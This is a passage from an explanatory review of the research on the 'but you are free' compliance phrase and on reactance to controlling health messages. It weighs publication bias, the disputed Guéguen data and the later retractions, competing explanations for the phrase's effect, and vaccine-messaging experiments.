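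Taken literally, the 6 per cent estimate also implies that researchers ran about 17 studies for every significant one. If the literature held 40 significant results, they would have run nearly 670 studies, most of them unpublished. Social psychologists probably did not run hundreds of street experiments and hide them. They could have produced a similar pattern with far fewer experiments by measuring several outcomes and reporting the one that worked, or by stopping as soon as the result became significant. The estimate may also be imprecise, because a few dozen results are a small sample for a method that relies on the shape of their distribution.

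These measures are consistent with the confidence interval around the average of 0.44, which is narrow and far from zero, because many weak results that point in the same direction can produce a precise average. The interval shows how much chance could have moved the average if the published experiments are a fair sample of all those conducted. If researchers withheld failed experiments, the average could be wrong even though the interval is narrow.

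The problem is common in psychology. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2023) argue in *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* that analysts must adjust for publication bias, but warn that most adjustment methods perform poorly under some conditions, such as when effects vary a great deal between studies. The diagnostics therefore justify an estimate of the phrase's effect below the average of 0.44, but applying a correction would not reliably show how far below.

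### Doubts about Guéguen's data

Publication bias arises when researchers report real results selectively. Critics of Guéguen's work raised the more basic question of whether some of his experiments took place as he described them.

In December 2017 Nick Brown and James Heathers, who check published papers for errors, made public an analysis of ten articles that Guéguen had written alone. They had sent it to the French Psychological Society two years earlier. Guéguen was publishing ten or more articles he had written alone in a typical year, and 20 in 2015. Many had hundreds or thousands of participants, yet he never named the assistants who must have done the fieldwork. The reported effects were often enormous, and some of the statistics were mathematically impossible.

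Some of the details were hard to believe. In one study, researchers stopped 500 young women in the street. All of them agreed to give their age, and all were between 18 and 25. In another, 99 assistants gave breath tests to 1,965 customers as they left bars. Brown and Heathers calculated that this required at least 21 breathalysers and about €1,500 of equipment, but Guéguen's paper mentioned no funding.

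Brown and Heathers asked for ordinary evidence of the work, such as assistants' names, field notes or emails arranging the shifts. Guéguen gave the society 25 undergraduate reports, none of which concerned the studies in question. In later answers he seemed to suggest that students paid their own expenses or found ways to avoid them. Brown and Heathers thought these replies didn't answer their specific questions.

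A French researcher who commented anonymously on their post partly defended Guéguen. The commenter wrote that French universities did not require ethical approval for non-medical research of this kind, and that Guéguen's fieldwork may have been coursework by hundreds of first- and second-year students, who would be hard to trace. Brown agreed that Guéguen sent many students out to collect data. But the published articles described fieldwork on a larger scale, often several full days in a row, which should have left records.

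Guéguen's employer, the Université de Bretagne-Sud, cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019. This matters for judging his conduct, but the data could still be unreliable, because untrained students could invent or miscount answers without their professor's knowledge.

The inquiry that bears most directly on the phrase also ended in 2019. Céline Darnon and Olivier Klein, the editors of the *International Review of Social Psychology*, had asked the psychologist Hans IJzerman to examine six of Guéguen's papers in their journal. Two were about telling people they are free. The first, by Pascual and Guéguen in 2002, was about the phrase itself, and its subtitle referred to "the paradox of a manipulative freedom". The second, by Dufourcq-Brana, Pascual and Guéguen in 2006, was about combining a declaration of freedom with the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a requester gets a small favour before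 asking for a larger one.

IJzerman had four independent methodologists check the statistics, and he separately looked for physical evidence that the studies had taken place. *Expression of Concern Regarding Six Articles by Dr. Nicolas Guéguen* (Darnon and Klein, 2019) reports that all six papers contained errors. In four, including the 2006 paper on declared freedom, the errors were serious enough that the findings might be unreliable. IJzerman's report raised suspicions of misconduct over two papers on other subjects and recommended retracting them. For the 2002 paper on the phrase, it recommended only a published correction (an erratum).

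The editors had promised to follow the recommendations but decided not to retract any of the papers. Darnon and Klein explained that Guéguen had finally replied to them, that the papers were old and that errors were common in work of that period. Research standards had changed since then, so they thought it difficult to establish misconduct with enough certainty. They issued expressions of concern about five papers, including the one from 2006, and left the status of the 2002 paper unchanged apart from the erratum.

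Pascual's conduct during the inquiry counts somewhat in favour of his work. Unlike Guéguen, he answered the investigators' questions about his paper. He also wrote the erratum and agreed with the text of the expression of concern.

### Which papers on the phrase are affected?

Other journals have since acted. The table draws on Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted*, the site's report on the retractions of 25 February 2025, its earlier coverage, and the *Expression of Concern About Dr. Nicolas Guéguen’s Article* (2020).

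| Year | Journal | Action | Subject of the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *International Review of Social Psychology* | Five expressions of concern and one erratum | Declared freedom (one concern and the erratum); four other subjects |
| 2020 | *Psychology of Music* | One retraction | Men carrying guitar cases |
| 2020 | *Letters on Evolutionary Behavioral Science* | One expression of concern | Women's risk-taking |
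| 2022 | *Journal of Social Psychology* | One retraction | Women wearing red |
| 2024 | *Social Influence* | Four expressions of concern | Touch, flowers and mimicry in courtship; asking for money with coins in hand |
| 2025 | *Perceptual and Motor Skills* | Five retractions | Hitchhiking, touch and eye contact |

None of the retracted papers in the table is about the BYAF phrase. Only two papers in the table, both on declared freedom and both from the 2019 inquiry, concern telling people they may refuse. The actions do not cover the original shopping-mall experiment of 2000, the wide set of tests that Guéguen, Joule and colleagues published in 2013, or Guéguen's solo 2016 paper on "You will probably refuse, but…".

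The lack of a notice on a paper is only weak evidence that its data are reliable, because each journal dealt only with its own papers and some acted very slowly. The *Journal of Social Psychology* retracted the paper on women wearing red seven years after critics first questioned it, according to Retraction Watch's *Paper about “sexual intent” of women wearing red retracted* (2022). The editors of *Social Influence* reviewed all the articles by Guéguen that they had published and flagged only four. But Brown told Retraction Watch that most of the ten they did not flag had the same problems, and the journal's investigation of the four stayed open because Guéguen had not responded.

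The methods of some affected papers closely resemble that of the bus-fare experiment. Two of the five papers retracted in 2025 tested whether touching people makes them more likely to comply with a request, and one of the papers flagged in 2024 tested whether people give more to someone who already has a few coins in one hand. The editors who retracted the five papers cited implausible methods, a lack of ethical approval and consent, and data that were implausible or wrongly analysed. They also cited out-of-date reference lists, which even Brown thought a poor reason. Brown believes that the problems affect dozens of Guéguen's papers, "perhaps even a hundred or more".

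This does not justify concluding that the phrase experiments were fabricated. Most had co-authors, several of whom have worked on the subject without Guéguen, and the procedure reported for the mall experiment, with only 80 people, is plausible. But a cautious reader would not give much weight to any result that depends on Guéguen's data alone.

The obvious remedy is to recalculate the average without his papers, which the online materials of Fillon and colleagues should make possible. The new average would depend on his share of the evidence and on how far his results differed from other people's. If his papers carried half of the weight in the average of 0.44 and their own average was 0.60, the remaining papers would average 0.28. If his results were no larger than the rest, the average would not change. The second case is plausible, since the 50-point gain for borrowing a phone came from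 an American team.

Removing Guéguen's papers would leave the other problems in place. Fabricated data with enormous effects would tend to raise a field's R-index, because huge effects make studies look statistically powerful. The very low score therefore suggests that many results barely reached significance or failed to, which is a weakness of the wider literature. Experiments in which the asker knows the hypothesis and chooses whom to stop have the same flaw whether they were run in France, the United States or Moldova.

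### What a convincing test would require

Fillon and colleagues ended by proposing improvements to the experiments, so that researchers could establish whether the effect exists and can be repeated. The weaknesses in the evidence suggest the main requirements: researchers would have to assign people at random, count everyone they stop, use a comparison sentence that does not mention freedom, preregister the outcome and the number of people, and publish the result whatever it is.

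If the true effect is the low-risk average, the phrase raises agreement from 20 per cent to a little over 23 per cent. An experiment would then need about 2,300 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase. Each group would have more than one and a half times as many people as the whole second cancer study.

On a related question, Schlund and colleagues compared giving people words to refuse with and telling them they had the right to refuse. Compliance had differed between the two conditions in an earlier study and a pilot, and the researchers used those results to set the sample size for a preregistered second study. In that study, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and they concluded that any effect on compliance was likely to be small. Both groups heard that they could refuse, so the comparison does not test the BYAF phrase against a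 plain request.

Psychologists have also shown that they can organise a test on the scale required. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024) reports an experiment with 4,898 participants, run by 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after the researchers stressed that they were free to choose, and others wrote the same kind of essay with little choice. Dissonance theory predicts that people who feel they chose freely will shift their opinion further towards what they wrote, because they cannot blame anyone else for writing it.

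The laboratories found no significant difference between the two groups. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that people who wrote against their own views changed their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral essay, whether or not they had acted of their own volition. The experiment measured attitudes after the act, not willingness to perform it, so the phrase could still raise compliance. But the result weakens one reason to expect that it would, the idea that people feel more committed to an act when told it is their own free choice.

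## Experiments on why the phrase might work

Researchers have offered at least five explanations of the phrase's effect. The usual one is that the phrase reduces reactance. It might also commit people more strongly to helping, make the request more polite, act as a courtesy that people want to return, or make people feel guilty about refusing. Fillon and colleagues found no clear effect in the seven studies at low risk of bias, so the effect may be small or absent. But the explanations make different predictions, and if one explanation's predictions held up in a fair test, that would be some evidence that the effect is real.

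### What each explanation predicts

The psychologist Charles Kiesler, who developed commitment theory, argued in 1971 that the more freely people feel they chose an act, the more committed to it they become. In a 1998 book, Robert-Vincent Joule and Jean-Léon Beauvois applied the idea to what they called freely consented submission (*soumission librement consentie*), in which people do what someone else wants while feeling that they chose to. Pascual and colleagues quote their view that "there is nothing easier than creating a context of freedom", since one sentence is enough. Experimenters in this tradition often ended their requests with remarks such as "up to you to choose". Guéguen and Pascual realised that nobody had tested the effect of those remarks on their own, and designed the bus-fare experiment to do so.

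Commitment most naturally explains what people do after they agree. Someone who freely agrees to keep a recycling diary should be more likely to keep it up for the month. It is less clear why the phrase would produce the first "yes", because a passer-by who has not yet agreed to anything has nothing to be committed to. Supporters of the theory answer that people are more likely to do what someone expects of them the freer they feel. Pascual and colleagues also cite larger gifts as a sign that the phrase commits people to the act.

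The politeness explanation draws on Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory that a polite request limits the threat to the other person's "face", which includes their wish not to be imposed on. A request for money is an imposition, and the phrase softens it. The reciprocity explanation is that the stranger makes a small concession by offering a way out, and the passer-by can return it only by giving what the stranger asked for. The guilt explanation is that people who are free to choose cannot blame anyone else if they refuse, so they may feel worse about refusing.

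| Explanation | Must the words be about the request? | Should a second mention of freedom help? | Should people perceive less threat to their freedom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | Yes on Brehm's definition, though some researchers say no | Yes, while any threat remains | Yes |
| Commitment | No, if people feel freer anyway | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Politeness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reciprocity | Yes | Probably | Not necessarily |
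| Guilt | Probably | Possibly | No |

Results on repetition don't help much in choosing between these explanations. In earlier French experiments, mentioning freedom twice worked better than mentioning it once, and supporters of commitment and reactance count this as evidence for their view. But mentioning it twice is also more polite, and arguably gives people more reason to return the courtesy.

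### The word "liberty" on a T-shirt

*Operationalizations of the “but you are free” technique with the word liberty* tried to separate the explanations by evoking freedom independently of the request. The politeness and reciprocity explanations depend on how people see the asker. The researchers argued that the reactance and commitment explanations require only a greater sense of freedom, whatever its source. If the word "liberty" on an asker's clothes had the same effect as the phrase, it would be evidence against politeness and reciprocity.

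In a Breton town, two women stopped 180 people and asked for money towards a wedding dress. They also told half of the people, "You are free to refuse". Their white T-shirts were blank or printed with LIBERTE or BELRETI, a meaningless scramble of the same letters.

The phrase raised giving from 38.9 to 54.4 per cent. When the shirt was blank, 33.3 per cent of people gave money, compared with 45 per cent when it read BELRETI and 61.7 per cent when it read LIBERTE. LIBERTE clearly did better than the blank shirt, but the comparison with BELRETI isolates the effect of the word's meaning, and that difference was only ten people out of 60. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 34 percentage points.

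The highest rate, 70 per cent, came from people who both heard the phrase and saw LIBERTE. The researchers concluded that two references to freedom work better than one. Their percentages imply 30 people in each of the six groups, which makes it possible to work out the rest:

| | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Blank or scrambled shirt | 19 of 60 gave (32%) | 28 of 60 gave (47%) |
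| LIBERTE shirt | 16 of 30 gave (53%) | 21 of 30 gave (70%) |

The researchers drew their conclusion by comparing people who had met both references to freedom, 70 per cent of whom donated, with everyone who had met only one, spoken or printed. In separate comparisons, adding the shirt to the phrase made a difference that just passes the usual significance test. Adding the phrase to the shirt brought in five more donors out of 30, which could easily be chance.

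Even if the shirt had a real effect, the printed word could have worked differently from the spoken phrase, so similar gains from the two do not show a shared cause. Earlier researchers had reported that the word "loving" on a T-shirt made people more willing to give blood, and that word has nothing to do with freedom. "Liberté" is also the first word of the French national motto, which ends with "fraternité". A pleasant, familiar word such as "bonjour" would have been a better comparison than an unreadable scramble.

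The result also fits reactance less well than the researchers suggested. Brehm's theory is about particular freedoms, and a passer-by who reads LIBERTE on a shirt does not learn from it that refusing is acceptable, so it is hard to see how the word would reduce the threat in the request. Commitment is also a doubtful explanation unless reading the word makes people feel that this decision is especially their own, which the researchers did not measure.

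The procedure also raises doubts. The women changed shirts after every ten people, so each shirt had only six turns in the afternoon, and a busy stretch of pavement or a change in the weather could have favoured one shirt. Of the 180 people, 148 were men, which suggests that the women did not stop whoever came next. Guéguen, whose data in other papers critics have questioned, co-wrote the paper.

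A second experiment, in the railway station, replaced the T-shirt with a ten-centimetre badge showing the Statue of Liberty. The badge made no difference compared with a blank one, and the phrase itself had only a marginal effect. The researchers suggested that the statue makes French people think of New York, or that hurried travellers did not look at the badge. Both are possible, but if a symbol's success would support reactance and commitment, the statue's failure should count against them at least a little. The researchers accepted that the badge might have failed because freedom has to be tied to the request, as the politeness and reciprocity explanations imply. They also said that they could not tell from their results whether commitment or reactance was the better explanation.

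### Reactance against politeness

Carpenter and Pascual compared the phrase with other wordings more directly in 2016. Their field study covered 372 people in France, 360 in Norway and 108 in the United States. Each person heard a direct request, a polite request or a request with the phrase, and the help went either to the asker or to a group. More people agreed to the request with the phrase than to either of the other versions. In a separate American survey, the phrase also lowered perceived threat to freedom more than the polite wording did.

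This is good evidence that the phrase has an effect that ordinary polite wording does not. Some of the evidence comes from outside France, although the American sample would have had only about 18 people for each of the six combinations.

The survey is weaker evidence against politeness theory. *Please and no, thank you* (2022) reports 12 experiments in which adding a polite word to a request did not significantly increase compliance (d = 0.11), so another request can easily outperform a polite one. More importantly, Brown and Levinson's theory is about reducing imposition, and a sentence that offers a way out does that more directly than "please". By their definition, the "but you are free" request may be the more polite one. Both theories would then predict lower perceived threat, and the survey results can't distinguish between them.

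Another version of the politeness account is that the phrase makes the asker seem friendlier, and people agree because they like the asker more. Researchers tested a model of this explanation with measures from 720 people in France, Romania and Russia, and it fitted the data poorly. This counts against the friendliness explanation, but the phrase could still make a request feel like less of an imposition without making people like the asker more.

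The reciprocity explanation has been tested less on its own. Another difficulty is that feeling pressed to return a favour can itself arouse reactance, as *Don't Tread on Me* notes. If passers-by saw the phrase as a favour that put them in debt, some should resist.

### Guilt and the awkwardness of refusing

The guilt account is based on research on the door-in-the-face technique, which may work because people feel guilty about refusing the first, larger request. Terrier, Joule and Marfaing varied how the requester responded to that first refusal. The technique worked less well when the requester treated the refusal as acceptable, and better when they treated it as unacceptable.

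A requester who uses the BYAF phrase tells people in advance that they may refuse. If guilt worked the same way here, the phrase should reduce agreement. The two situations are not identical, since a person can feel guilty about having refused one request without expecting to feel guilty about refusing the next. *Door-in-the-Face and But-You-Are-Free* discussed the effects of both techniques, alone and combined, in terms of guilt and responsibility, but the finding by Terrier and colleagues makes a shared mechanism harder to defend.

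Inviting people to object to a request can make it harder for them to refuse. In 1997 Michael Patch, Vicky Hoang and Anthony Stahelski asked students to interview acquaintances about how they spent their free time. They told some of the students to say so if the request seemed inappropriate or made them feel pressured. Of those students, 49 per cent agreed, compared with 34 per cent of the others. The researchers suggested that people usually refuse a stranger without giving their real reason, but the invitation to complain made a refusal look like an accusation, so agreeing was less awkward. After a further experiment, they rejected the simpler explanation that the extra words just made the asker seem polite.

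"You are free to refuse" does not invite a complaint, so it may not have this effect. But the example shows that a considerate sentence can increase agreement by putting people in a more difficult position, and a researcher who only counts donations would not notice this.

In *Please and no, thank you*, people refused sooner and complied less when they could reply "No, thank you" than when they had to say a blunt "No" (d = −0.34). This creates a problem for the reactance account. If "but you are free" works as the theory describes, it removes some people's urge to refuse in order to assert themselves, but it also lets reluctant people refuse without seeming rude. Agreement can rise only if the first group is larger than the second. Alternatively, the phrase may do little to make refusing less awkward, in which case it can reduce reactance without losing people who would have agreed out of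 embarrassment.

### A theory for opposite sentences

Guéguen's 2016 experiment with "You will probably refuse, but…" helps test how much reactance can explain. Shortly before Christmas, three young men wearing a charity's T-shirts stopped 640 people in two Breton towns. They described the charity's work with seriously ill children and said, "You are probably interested in organizations for children with health problems." They then told half of the people that they would probably refuse. Of the 320 people who heard this prediction, 125 gave money (39.1 per cent), compared with 80 of the 320 who didn't hear it (25 per cent). The average gift was slightly lower with the prediction, at 2.25 euros compared with 2.44, but the difference could be due to chance.

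Guéguen proposed that people gave to restore a threatened freedom to say yes. A theory this flexible can explain nearly any result, but that objection is not fatal, because researchers can sometimes say beforehand which freedom a message will threaten. *Don't Tread on Me* describes "Truth", a Florida anti-smoking campaign that presented cigarettes as manipulative. This made tobacco the threat to people's freedom, which they restored by not smoking.

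In Guéguen's experiment, the charity collector threatened people's freedom, and they supposedly restored it by giving him what he wanted. Reactance is an odd explanation for this, because it also makes people hostile to whoever threatens them. Guéguen's alternative explanation, impression management, is more straightforward. The collector had just said that the person was probably interested in sick children, then predicted that they would not help. Giving a couple of euros was a cheap way to avoid looking hypocritical.

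He also mentioned that the sentence might work as "placebic" information, extra words that people respond to without thinking about what they mean. The prediction of refusal increased giving by 14 percentage points. In the larger cancer-donation study, the BYAF phrase and a remark that many others had donated each increased it by about 14 points. The match is partly luck, since the places, charities and askers differed, but three sentences with such different meanings may have worked because each made the request longer or held people's attention.

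Among people who heard the phrase in the French, Romanian and Russian studies, those who remembered it agreed more often than those who did not, which suggests that the words do not work only as noise. But people who had decided to help may have listened more carefully, so remembering the phrase could be a result of agreeing.

An extra condition in which the collector says, "You will probably accept, but I wonder if you could help," would separate some of these accounts. By Guéguen's reasoning, this wording threatens the freedom to refuse, so fewer people should give. If any added sentence helps, more should give. Impression management could also increase giving, because people would want to live up to the collector's good opinion.

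### Would measuring reactance settle the question?

A natural reply to the objection is that researchers can ask people which freedom a sentence threatened, but Guéguen did not. The 2015 T-shirt paper called for measures of reactance and commitment. Carpenter and Pascual's survey measured perceived threat, which is the step before reactance in the theory. But *Don't Tread on Me* cites their work for the claim that the phrase reduces reactance itself.

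According to the theory, the BYAF phrase should make people feel less threat to their freedom to refuse, while the prediction of refusal should make them feel more threat to their freedom to accept. To test this, researchers would have to ask about each freedom separately, because a general question about whether the asker was trying to decide for them would mix up the two.

It also matters whether people are asked about a request's politeness before or after they decide how to respond. Juanchich, Sirota and Bonnefon ran six experiments on politeness and charitable giving. When real donations were at stake, indirect wording did not make requests seem more polite and had no consistent effect on giving. People's decisions predicted how polite they thought the request was, whatever its wording. One experiment gave causal evidence that people adjusted their judgement of politeness to justify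 their decision.

The same could happen with reactance. Someone who has just refused to give to a charity may say the collector was pushy, because that sounds better than not wanting to give. Researchers who measured threat after the decision would then find that people who reported feeling less threatened gave more, even if threat had no influence on giving. Asking before the decision creates a different problem, because a question about pressure may make people notice it.

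A better experiment would vary the threat as well as measure it. Researchers could make some requests pushy and others mild, randomly assign the phrase within each type, and ask a separate random group how threatened they felt before deciding. If reactance is the cause, the phrase should increase compliance most when the request is pushy and little when people felt no threat. Commitment theory doesn't obviously predict that pattern. Politeness theory would predict something similar, though, and it may describe the same relief from imposition as reactance theory in different terms.

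### Removing pressure or adding a bond

The data slightly favor explanations in which the phrase makes a request feel less like an imposition. Carpenter and Pascual found the lower threat that these explanations require, and the phrase outperformed ordinary polite wording in the field. But nobody has shown that the lower threat caused the extra agreement. Reactance also has no clear advantage over a well-stated politeness theory as an explanation.

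The commitment explanation has less support. The T-shirt result is compatible with it but does not test it. In the recycling experiment, the phrase increased the number of people who kept their diaries, but that could be because more people had agreed to start one. Larger gifts in the shopping mall study are not reliable evidence of commitment either, because the comparison depended on only four donors in the plain group. In the second cancer-donation study, the phrase barely changed the reasons donors gave, which does not favour any of the explanations.

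Why the phrase works matters for the people who say yes. If it works by removing pressure, the extra donors are people who had little against giving and would otherwise have refused mainly to assert themselves. If it works through commitment, reciprocity or guilt, it gives people a new reason to comply that is unrelated to the merits of the request, and they could agree out of obligation to something they did not want.

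Experimenters could look for this difference by letting people change their minds. An assistant would collect the money and leave, and a second person would then offer every donor a private chance to take it back. If the phrase works through guilt or the wish to repay a courtesy, those feelings should weaken once the asker has gone, so people who heard the phrase should reclaim their money more often than people who gave after a plain request. If it works through commitment, they should reclaim it less often, because they feel bound by a choice they see as their own. If it only removes pressure, both groups should reclaim it about equally often.

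## Experiments on controlling and autonomy-supportive messages

The street experiments measured compliance, but a leaflet on vaccines or drinking is usually meant to change what readers think as well as what they do. Communication researchers have spent about twenty years measuring how the wording of such messages affects reactance. Their experiments are closer than the street studies to correcting a mistaken belief, although most test advice, such as to floss or exercise, rather than factual claims.

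### Measuring anger and negative thoughts

For decades after 1966, researchers inferred reactance from its supposed effects. If people ignored a pushy message or did the opposite, researchers concluded that it had aroused reactance, but they couldn't check this explanation because they hadn't measured reactance itself. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, describes how common it became to blame reactance whenever a message failed.

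In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen disputed Brehm's view that reactance could not be measured directly. They ran two experiments, on flossing and on student drinking, with messages that threatened readers' freedom to different degrees. They then compared four accounts of how readers come to reject a message. Readers might only argue back in their heads, only get angry, or do both, with each separately affecting their attitude. Or anger and negative thoughts might be so mixed that their effects could not be separated. This last account, the intertwined model, fitted the data best on both topics, and anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally.

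Researchers measure anger by asking readers to rate, from 0 to 4, how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them. They measure negative thoughts by asking readers to write down whatever went through their minds. Assistants divide the answers into separate thoughts, remove statements of feeling and anything irrelevant, and count the negative thoughts that remain. The work is slow, and some thoughts are hard to classify. Reynolds-Tylus gives the example of "Is this claim true?", which could be hostile or curious. Some researchers therefore let participants classify their own thoughts, or replace the exercise with a few rating scales.

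The measure of reactance is hard to interpret when the message is factual. A reader who lists three sound objections to a weak argument scores higher on negative thoughts than one who accepts it, whether they were protecting their freedom or just thinking carefully. Annoyance is ambiguous too, because bad grammar or an ugly font can cause it. Researchers therefore now measure perceived threat to freedom separately and check whether it explains the wording's effect on reactance.

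Later work has mostly supported the model. In 2013 Stephen Rains pooled 20 studies with 4,942 participants and found that the intertwined model again fitted best. In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) found in an online experiment with 955 people that the two-step process, from threat to reactance, explained the data better than the alternatives. A good fit shows that these reactions occur together in the expected pattern, but not how much they matter for persuasion.

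### How much forceful wording costs

In the standard experiment, one group reads a message full of words like "must" and another reads the same advice softened with "perhaps" or "maybe". According to the theory, the forceful wording makes people perceive a threat, the threat arouses reactance, and reactance makes them less favourable to the advice. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pools 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024 and gives average correlations for the first and last of these steps.

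| Relationship | Average correlation | Effect sizes pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Forceful wording and anger | 0.21 | 28 |
| Forceful wording and negative thoughts | 0.17 | 25 |
| Forceful wording and both combined | 0.20 | 53 |
| Anger and persuasion | −0.23 | 42 |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | −0.18 | 39 |

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, used 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants to examine how reactance relates to perceived threat and to persuasion. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that they found a strong association between perceived threat and reactance but a relatively weak one between reactance and persuasion. Results varied widely across studies. Ma and colleagues also counted the threatening features in each message, such as commands, absolute claims and exclamation marks, and found that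 messages with more of them did not produce a stronger reaction. A writer therefore can't estimate how threatening a message will be just by counting these features.

The correlations in the table imply that forceful wording reduces persuasion only slightly through reactance. If wording affected persuasion only by making people angry, the correlation between forceful wording and persuasion would be 0.21 × −0.23, or about −0.05. If readers of the forceful version were randomly paired with readers of the mild version, the forceful version's reader would be angrier in about 62 pairs out of 100 but less persuaded in only about 53, where 50 would mean no effect.

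A study would need about 1,700 people in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small. The studies that Ma and colleagues pooled averaged about 300 participants. Split into two equal groups, that many participants would give a study roughly a 13 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

Even −0.05 may overestimate the harm done by anger. Experimenters randomly assign the wording but not the anger, and a smoker may get angry at an anti-smoking message because they already disagree with it.

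Forceful wording may also help persuade people, because a clear instruction is easier to understand than a hint and may suggest that the matter is serious. In *Examining the Use of Alternative Restoration Scripts on the Psychological Reactance Process*, Bernard tested exercise and nutrition messages on 396 people. Forceful language made them feel more threatened, angrier and more critical than milder language did, as reactance theory predicts. It was still more persuasive, in that it left them with more positive attitudes.

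### Adding a sentence about choice

A restoration postscript appeals to campaign writers because it lets them keep a clear instruction and soften it afterwards. In 2007 Claude Miller and colleagues gave college students a message promoting physical activity. It ended either with a postscript that included the words "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself." or with a filler passage stating that questions about the message would follow. The students who read the postscript perceived less threat to their freedom.

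The filler makes this a fairer comparison than most of the street experiments, in which one group heard a longer request. But the outcome measure closely resembles the treatment. The usual questionnaire asks whether the message tried to make a decision for the reader, and the postscript has just said it did not. Some people may repeat what they read without feeling any less pushed.

Later tests gave mixed results. Elena Bessarabova and colleagues (2017) found that adding a postscript to a recycling message lowered perceived threat when the message was forceful but made no difference when it was mild. The caution in *Don't Tread on Me* about postscripts after gentle wording rests on an earlier experiment by Bessarabova's team. The chapter also cites a 2022 study of messages urging bystanders to step in, as evidence that postscripts can strengthen people's intentions to follow a message's recommendation.

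Brian Quick and colleagues (2015) found no benefit from a postscript in radio advertisements for organ donation. Reynolds-Tylus points out that their postscript had fewer than ten words, compared with more than fifty in the earlier experiments, and that listeners heard it instead of reading it. Either difference could explain the null result. However, the radio postscript is closer in length to the BYAF phrase, which originally had nine words. The earlier, successful postscripts were short paragraphs about the reader's freedom, so their results may not carry over to a single clause.

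Some experiments gave people an actual choice instead of telling them they had one. Shen (2015) had students read advice about skin cancer that recommended either one protective measure or a choice of two, such as sunscreen or protective clothing. Students with two options perceived less threat to their freedom and felt less reactance, especially when the wording was controlling. In a 2019 experiment, Reynolds-Tylus and colleagues listed five ways of saving energy or water and told people either to do all five or to choose the ones that suited their lifestyle. Those who could choose felt less reactance, but they were also asked to do less, which would itself make the request less annoying.

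### What is the gentle message compared with?

The standard experiment compares a controlling message with one that stresses people's freedom. Without a neutral message, it can't show whether the pressure reduced people's willingness to follow the advice or the words about freedom increased it. Suppose people rate their willingness at 3.2 out of 5 after the controlling message and 3.6 after the other. If a neutral message would also have scored 3.6, the pressure lowered willingness and the words about freedom had no effect. If it would have scored 3.2, the words about freedom accounted for the whole difference.

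The same ambiguity affects some of the best-known results. In a 1991 experiment by Bensley and Wu, college students drank more after a forceful, high-threat message against alcohol than after a gentle, low-threat one. *Don't Tread on Me* calls this a boomerang effect. But that comparison alone can't rule out that the forceful message had no effect on drinking and the gentle one reduced it.

Researchers often treat low-controlling and autonomy-supportive language as one category, which covers both softer verbs and explicit statements that the decision belongs to the reader. Replacing "you must" with "you could" removes pressure, whereas the BYAF phrase corresponds to adding "the choice is yours" to a message that never said "must". The postscript experiments isolate the added words, but Bessarabova and colleagues found a benefit only after a forceful message, where the writer could have avoided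 the problem by using less forceful language.

### Voluntary, neutral and mandatory vaccination

Two Finnish experiments on vaccination compared three versions of a message. For *Trait reactance as psychological motivation to reject vaccination*, Soveri, Karlsson and colleagues (2023) recruited 398 adults through Facebook and asked them to imagine that a dangerous new virus was spreading. Everyone read that a vaccine existed and that they would receive an appointment. One version added that vaccination was voluntary, another that it was mandatory, and the third added neither. The researchers preregistered the design and the analysis.

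*Don't Tread on Me* also measured trait reactance, a person's general tendency to see situations as threats to their freedom. People high in this trait agree with statements such as "I find contradicting others stimulating". It found that the mandatory version aroused more reactance than the voluntary one only among these people.

Highly reactant people were less willing than others to be vaccinated from the start, and neither the framing nor further information about the vaccine's safety and benefits measurably changed their willingness. The mandate did make them angrier. In a later paper from the same group, stressing that vaccination was voluntary, compared with not mentioning it, did not offset the effect of the trait.

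The experiment could have missed a small benefit. About 130 people read each version, so a simple comparison of two versions would reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more. The effect implied by the pooled correlations is several times smaller than that.

Soveri and colleagues also followed two other groups to see whether the trait came before the attitude. They had measured trait reactance in 199 people about a year before the COVID-19 pandemic and in 293 parents about two years before it. In spring 2020, people with higher scores were less willing to accept a future COVID-19 vaccine. For each standard deviation increase in the trait, willingness was lower by 0.33 standard deviations in the first group and 0.16 in the second. The scores from 2018 and 2019 could not have been a reaction to pandemic rules, so the questionnaire measured something lasting.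 However, some psychologists doubt that it is reactance and suspect that such scales mostly measure negative emotion.

In *Testing Psychological Inoculation to Reduce Reactance to Vaccine-Related Communication*, Karlsson, Mäki and colleagues (2024) used three leaflets about a vaccine for an invented disease, "green fever".

| Leaflet | Position of the authorities | Typical sentence |
|---|---|---|
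| Low threat | Vaccines are available to anyone who wants them | "The decision is entirely up to you." |
| Medium threat | They recommend vaccination to everyone | "It is recommended that also you take the vaccine." |
| High threat | They demand that everyone take responsibility | "You too must take responsibility and get vaccinated." |

Each of the 710 participants read one leaflet and then rated how angry, frustrated and irritated they felt, and how willing they were to have the vaccine. Karlsson and colleagues found no significant difference on either outcome between the low-threat leaflet, which told people that the decision was entirely theirs, and the medium-threat leaflet, which gave an ordinary recommendation.

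This is the most relevant comparison for the BYAF phrase, but the low-threat leaflet also left out the authorities' recommendation to vaccinate. The assurance may have made readers slightly more willing to get vaccinated, and the missing recommendation may have made them slightly less willing, so the two effects could have cancelled out. A better test would use the medium leaflet and add only the sentence about the decision.

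The high-threat leaflet aroused more reactance than the medium-threat one, particularly in people high in trait reactance. It made those people less willing to be vaccinated, but made people low in the trait more willing. In this sample, 72 per cent scored below the middle of the trait scale, so a health authority that gave up forceful language to avoid offending the minority might persuade fewer of the others. The participants were volunteers from Facebook and 87 per cent were women, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

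Karlsson and colleagues also warned half of the participants beforehand that the text might make them feel their freedom was under attack, and asked them not to let this affect their judgement. Such warnings had reduced reactance to messages about alcohol and soft drinks in earlier studies, but the warning did not help with the vaccine leaflets.

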